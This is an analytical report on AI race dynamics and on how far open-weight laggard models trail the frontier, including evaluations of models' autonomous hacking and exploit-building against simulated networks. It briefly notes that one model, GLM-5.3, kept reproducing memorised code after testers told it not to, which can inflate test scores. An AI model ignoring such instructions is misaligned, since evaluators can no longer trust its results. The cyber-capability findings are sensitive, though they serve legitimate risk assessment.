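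The arithmetic is easiest if the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. Two level firms that race instead of pacing each gain an extra 1 − g units of capability per unit of time, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, racing is more profitable than pacing even for the two firms together, and pacing collapses. A firm whose rival will race anyway loses growth of (1 − g)α if it slows down, and its rival's progress hurts it just the same, so it will slow down alone only if λ is larger than (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs create three regions, shown here for the example values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

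| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

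In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the leader expects the follower to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. If the follower will race forever, the leader races too, because racing earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, while slowing until the follower catches up and then racing earns it 0.3396. If the follower will start pacing once it catches up, the leader slows down immediately and both firms stay safe.

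A laggard developing at full speed is therefore not necessarily a problem in this model. Its progress adds no risk while it is behind, and if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all. The laggard is a problem if it will not stop when it catches up. The leader may also refuse to wait if it is already so far above the safety threshold that it would lose too much from a long pause.

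This favourable view of a fast follower assumes that only the frontier is dangerous. If a follower could cause a disaster with an AI model above a fixed danger threshold, as with misuse in biology, its speed would add to the risk. The firms in the game also choose only their speed, so neither can be careless by skipping tests or weakening its safeguards.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm keeps its newest capabilities internal for a time L, and they affect profits and risk only once deployed. A firm that secretly races for that time builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, where g is the paced speed as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race as punishment, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

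If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the delay. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any delay. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard never rises above the upper one, they can sustain it only if the delay is below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the effective delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their internal progress. A public ranking of released models would not be enough, because it would not show the internal progress that gives a firm the opportunity to cheat.

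### What models of equal competitors add

Two other models from 2026 deal mainly with how many firms compete, so they say less about laggards. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this is because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A laggard could keep racing for the same reason.

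Gan separates two reasons for a lab to race. The lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's illustrative numbers, three identical labs that race finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan's formula for the prize can also describe unequal labs. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55% chance of winning. A lab six months behind two level rivals would have a 24% chance, compared with 33% if all three were level.

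With those odds, being six months behind hardly changes the incentive to hurry. Each month saved would raise the laggard's expected payoff by about 2.4% through better odds, compared with 2.5% for a lab that is level. A laggard in this kind of contest neither gives up nor becomes desperate. This differs from Stafford and colleagues' result because the prize in Gan's model depends smoothly on arrival times, and a few months never put it out of reach.

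The models also give different results for developers that are level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, level teams take no precautions. Gan considers labs that stay exactly level because they publish every capability finding immediately, and finds that they slow to the pace of the common rule. The results differ because a level team in the older model can still pull ahead by taking a risk, while a lab that publishes everything cannot. Real open releases come late and leave much out, so they bring a laggard closer but still allow the leader to pull away again.

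Sources also disagree about how rivals respond to one lab's restraint. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small slowdown, depending on the size of the prize and the number of labs. They respond to a large slowdown by slowing down too, but only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

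### An experiment with players who could cut corners

The models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually play. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

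Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. A player who chose it earned 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while one who chose safe development earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

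Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give players a strong incentive to make an unsafe choice. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, each player earns 59 points if both are always safe. If one player makes a single unsafe choice while the other stays safe, the unsafe player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

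Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be related to unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups.

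The researchers reached the finding in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, after these predictions had failed. They used regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how the odds of an unsafe choice changed with the state of the race. The clearest association was with the opponent's last move. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for an unsafe move by the opponent was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who was about level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were therefore about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

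The evidence about position is weaker. In the same regression, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being behind was associated with more unsafe choices. This coefficient applies only after a round in which both players chose safely, and estimating the effect in other situations requires adding the regression's other terms.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step behind |
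|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 34% higher |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −0.078 | 8% higher |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +0.170 | 16% lower |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 19% lower |

After choosing unsafe development themselves, players who were behind seem to have been less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report separate significance tests for the last three rows, but the change that comes with a player's own unsafe choice is significant (p = 0.011). The −0.296 estimate shrinks to −0.238 and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. A simpler regression that gives position the same effect in every situation shows no clear effect.

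The coefficient on the opponent's last move also falls, to 0.282 (p = 0.057), in a regression that allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

Winners were on average less safe than losers, and the rules guarantee this. Both players start even and play the same number of rounds, so the only way to get ahead is to make more unsafe choices. Any player who is behind has therefore been the more careful one so far. Real developers can also be behind because they started late or have less computing power. The experiment had no such players, so it cannot show how someone who starts at a disadvantage behaves.

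Another difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and the public. People might take more risk when the harm falls on others, or less if they care about them. The loser faced no risk, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payments for unsafe development without danger. A real laggard would not be protected from a disaster its own model caused.

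Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing unsafe development did best. At 60%, starting unsafe and then copying the opponent did best, and at 90%, starting safe and then copying did. A high enough risk can therefore favour caution at the start of a race, but the real players were no safer at 90% than at 60%.

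### From players to companies

Neither the models nor the experiment establishes that real laggards are less careful because they are behind. In the models, they would be if they still had a chance of winning, cutting corners improved that chance, and they strongly wanted to avoid losing. Those conditions may hold for some companies but not others. A company that can make money by selling a cheaper model some months after the leader has less reason to cut corners than one that needs to be first.

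Another assumption in the models is that developers take less care in order to move faster. Some precautions do take time, such as a long round of testing before release. Others, such as filters on a finished product, may mostly require money and staff. A laggard without such filters may be short of money or indifferent to the danger, and it might not become more careful if it caught up.

Comparing the safety grades of leaders and laggards cannot separate these explanations. If laggards score worse, being behind may have made them careless, or a lack of money may have caused both the lag and the low grades. It would be more informative to follow the same company over time and check whether it shortens its testing when it falls behind and lengthens it after catching up.

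The models more strongly support the claim that a close laggard, or a mistaken belief in one, can make a leader less careful. The frontier-only rule may then be right about where the danger is but a poor guide to reducing it. A longer lag could give the leader time for more precautions, but a real company need not use the time that way.

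## How many months laggards are behind overall

Researchers measure how far behind a laggard is by counting the time since a leader's model first scored at least as high as the laggard's best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier.

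By December 3, the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag grows by a day each day until the laggard's next release. If a laggard releases a new model every three months, and each is two months behind at release, its lag climbs from two months to five between releases and averages three and a half. Measuring the lag only on release day therefore makes a laggard look closer than averaging it over time does.

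### Combining many tests into one score

Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, and a plain average would favor those tested on easier ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, solves this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If some students take an easy exam and others a hard one, their marks are not comparable, but students who take both provide evidence of how much harder the second one is. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, choosing the values that best explain which questions each student answered correctly. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions.

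A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI scales scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

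The Epoch Capabilities Index works much the same way, but it also estimates how steeply success on each benchmark rises with ability. Both methods reduce a model to a single number, which hides uneven skills. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on a mathematics test, slightly better than GPT-5's 92%, but 56% on a software engineering test where GPT-5 scored 63%. It trailed GPT-5 by even more in hacking. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but someone who weighted mathematics heavily would find almost no lag, so the overall figure depends partly on the mix of tests.

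### Estimates from two months to ten

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by three months on average. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

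Another comparison of open-weight and closed models, from spring 2026, uses 17 benchmarks without combining them into one score. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first passes each threshold to when an open-weight model does. This produced about 110 measurements of the gap.

| Source | Date | Method | Who is behind | Lag |
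|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Open-weight models | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Open-weight models | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Item response theory, 16 benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Item response theory, 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Spring 2026 | Time between passing the same marks | Open-weight models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
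| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between public and private tests. Questions from public tests circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also train their models on similar tasks. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs from one programming language to another. It scored 44% on PortBench,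 against 60% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it had appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test.

Private tests are therefore the better guide, though they can exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve slightly degraded versions. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. But even small choices can affect scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

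The estimates also cover different groups of laggards. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two groups overlap heavily, and the 17-benchmark comparison gives nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards if it includes only Chinese open-weight models. Neither group includes American laggards that keep their models closed. One such model, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier. Meta was thus closer to the frontier than open-weight models were on average.

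### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the capability that laggards have now. People preparing defences need to know how soon laggards will match what the leaders have now, which nobody can measure until it happens. A laggard that is G points behind and gains v points a month will need G/v months to get there. The figures above are roughly G/u, where u is the number of points a month the leaders gained when they covered the same G points. The two are equal only if the laggard now moves as fast as the leaders did then.

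Epoch AI's figures suggest that the difference can be large. Epoch compares the 8-point gap in 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A laggard that gained points at that pace would need about eight months to reach the current frontier, twice the backward lag of four months. One reason is that the leaders' scores rise in jumps. If one release takes the frontier from 150 to 154, a laggard that later scores 151 gets the same backward lag as one that scores 154, even though it is three points further behind.

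A backward-looking method also leaves out every score that no laggard has reached yet. Some of those scores will take laggards a long time to reach, and the method will count those long lags only after a laggard catches up. This is another reason not to read a short backward lag as a forecast.

### Models that the leaders have not released

These comparisons mostly date the frontier by publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader has a capability for three months before releasing it, and a laggard matches it four months after the release, the laggard is seven months behind the leader's internal models. Laggards may also hold models back before release, so the public figures understate the true lag only to the extent that leaders hold theirs back longer than laggards do.

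Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic offered to only a limited group in spring 2026, gives some idea of how far a company can be ahead of its own public products. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the trend's rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released more widely that April, was only about one point above the trend.

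However, a company's restricted model can be far ahead of its own public models but only slightly ahead of a competitor's. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 80% and its public Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Other evidence suggests much smaller private leads. The evaluator METR published a chart of Anthropic's progress that includes some unreleased models. In a series of forum posts, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noted that two of the unreleased models differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. These two models may not be representative, but outsiders have little other evidence.

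Whether to measure the lag from leaders' private models or their released ones depends on the risk. Private models count fully if the danger is that a leader will lose control of them or use them to seize power. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, a private lead matters mainly because it may give defenders extra time.

### When the same lag is a larger gap

A lag in months also doesn't fully measure how much less capable a laggard is. The difference in capability is the lag multiplied by the leaders' pace, and that pace has increased. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers started training models to reason at length. Epoch AI later found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The exception was a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

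METR then examined whether Anthropic had sped up again, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a laggard four months behind trails by as much capability as one 7.6 months behind did before the change.

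Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which would make a four-month lag equivalent to 5.6 months at the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

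*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers another explanation for the figures. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both may have sped up because of large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI's earlier pace, and the frontier did not double its speed a second time. A lag of a given number of months would then mean a larger gap in capability than in 2023, but not much larger than in 2025. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account better than its figure for Anthropic alone.

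If the leaders speed up, the lag in months will stay short only if the laggards speed up too. Suppose a laggard is four months behind when the leaders double their pace, and the laggard's pace stays the same. A year later, the backward lag has grown to eight months. The laggard will need sixteen more months to reach the level the leaders have by then, because it has to cover their faster progress at its old speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's recent backward lag of two to three months suggests that the best laggards have kept up so far.

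OpenAI's data on pretraining loss appear to show a much sharper acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, a model four months behind OpenAI's would have had a loss 0.007 higher before the change and 0.052 higher after it, a gap about seven times as large.

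That does not make the gap in usable skills seven times larger. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

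The break in the loss data does not appear in the Epoch index or METR's own capability index either. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The sudden fall in loss may not continue, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements in quick succession. If so, part of the fall is a one-time catch-up. Laggards would face a bigger gap for now, but it would not keep widening at the same rate.

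Months are the right unit for judging when laggards will reach a fixed danger threshold, but the capability gap matters more when the outcome depends on one developer's advantage over another. If the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap, which makes it easier for one company to overpower the others and for leaders' models to defend against laggards' models.

### Whether the gap has changed since 2024

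The lag in months has shown no clear trend since 2024. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. But in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then grew until spring 2026. The comparison's figures for 2023 and 2024 rely partly on self-reported scores from developers, so they are less reliable than its recent results.

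Epoch AI's estimates rose from three months to four, which is weak evidence that the gap widened. The accompanying rise from 7 points to 8 is even weaker evidence, because Epoch AI recalculated its scores in between. OpenAI's o3, for example, moved from 144 to 147, which is more than the gap changed. CAISI's estimates fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but they cover two models released less than two months apart.

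The gap in capability has probably widened more than the gap in months. On the Progress Index, the leaders took 84 days in the summer of 2026 to go from about 323 points to about 337, and at most 93 more days to reach Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368. A three-month lag therefore meant a gap of roughly 14 points in the summer and 31 points by December. A single strong release accounts for much of that increase, so the increase may not be typical.

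Measurement error makes small changes in the lag hard to interpret. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But its confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range eight months earlier, while the top is above GPT-5.5's score. The lag is less uncertain than this implies if errors push all the models' scores in the same direction, as the similar shapes of their intervals suggest. Measurement may also become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

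The evidence rules out a typical lag of several years for the best laggards, but it isn't enough to choose confidently between three months and eight. Under the invented hazards in the earlier worked example, this uncertainty matters a good deal for the coming year but little over five years. Total risk in the first year would be 9.7% with a three-month lag and 5.1% with an eight-month lag. Over five years, the laggard's own contribution would be about 44% with the shorter lag and 41% with the longer one.

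## How far behind laggards are on dangerous capabilities

The lag in dangerous capabilities may be longer or shorter than the overall lag. The best evidence is on hacking, because testers can build a practice system and check whether a model broke into it. Evidence on biology and on the ability to act without supervision is much weaker.

### Short tasks and long attacks

In one of two tests of the hacking lag in July 2026, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that call for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security training, while the eight hardest normally take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro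 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best hacking models of its time.

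AISI estimated from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The new range is based on only two models, and AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

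The laggards' models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts partly make up for lower skill, because an attacker can try more often or choose more targets, but they don't help if the model can never get past a particular step.

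CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months. In overall ability, CAISI had matched it with a model about six months older, so by CAISI's measures GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general.

Four months was still a large gap, because the frontier had just jumped. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest increases in hacking ability since it began testing. The jump is clear on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test. An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into an attack. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. AISI warned that the short lag it had measured did not predict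 whether later open-weight models would match the April jump.

### Kimi K3's one success in ten

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, three months after that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leaders. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most severe outcome on this test is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

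On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Leaders had first shown that ability in the spring. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the network in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. GPT-5.5 completed it three times. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind the leaders in completing the network at all, and further behind in completing it reliably.

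With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on one real network would not be independent, because a failed attempt could alert its owners, but an attacker could spread attempts over many networks.

The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets. Nobody defends it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route through it. Success there is evidence that a model could break into badly protected networks, but little evidence that it could break into well-protected ones.

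### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two share the same base model, and hacking ability rose faster than the company expected as it expanded the later stages of training. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks for safety testing. It reported these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's best model in the comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol |
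|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Axios' headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) fits the first row of the table much better than the other two. GLM-5.3 scored highest on CyberGym, but its lead of less than one point is within the margin of error for a single run of 1,507 tasks. Every model in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym no longer separates them well, but the exploit-building tests do. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol built more than twice as many exploits as GLM-5.3, and its lead grew from 111 tasks when the models had two hours to 163 when they had six.

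Outside tests support some of Z.ai's results. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic tested the model too, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, like Mythos Preview, it is good at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in showing that an unrestricted rival is dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own best hacking models. But GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54% in Z.ai's tests is also close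 to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, even allowing for Z.ai's scores running two or three points above CAISI's for models both tested.

By August, a laggard had largely matched the April jump in exploit building. Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 was reassuring for only about a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still cites that result as a sign that open-weight models may be less of a threat than the alarm over them suggests. The result is sound evidence about Kimi K3, but it is a poor guide to later laggards.

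The US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3's lag in hacking at around four months, AsiaOne reports. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts it at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Both estimates could be matching GLM-5.3 to roughly the same older models but counting back from different dates. Four months before GLM-5.3's release in August is April, and six to seven months before Epoch AI published its estimate in mid-October is March or April.

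Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking is longer than its four-month estimate for overall capability, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggested the opposite. The evidence therefore does not show whether laggards are generally further behind in hacking than in other skills.

Another tester, the security firm Irregular, found a wider gap in longer attacks. It reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for any openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. AsiaOne also reports that in other tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to, which can inflate scores on published problems.

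### The frontier moves on to hardened networks

GPT-6 Astra also shows how quickly the frontier can pull ahead again after a laggard improves. It scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GLM-5.3 had scored 54% and 15%, though in tests that Z.ai ran itself. A perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress, so OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the new version.

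AISI had meanwhile built a harder network, Zero Energy, with a security firm's help. It follows many recommended security practices, and nobody planted a route through it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results that AISI published on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts that finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

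The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives no direct result for a laggard. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in AISI's testing, and it beat GLM-5.3 by a wide margin at building exploits, so GLM-5.3 would very probably fail as well.

The result is a limited guide to real networks because Zero Energy had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model's average success rate at evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If people are watching a real network for intruders, this lack of progress in evasion could matter more than skill at building exploits.

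### Far behind the frontier and still dangerous

How capable a model must be to be dangerous depends on what it attacks. OpenAI bases its "Critical" threshold on hard targets. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI believes its December results support a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

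The laggards fall well short of that standard. The threshold for attacking a small, badly protected company is much lower, and Kimi K3 crossed it in July, at least occasionally. The leaders' progress since then has not made Kimi K3 less able to attack such a company. The frontier-only rule therefore works better for well-protected targets, which only the newest models can threaten, than for weakly protected ones.

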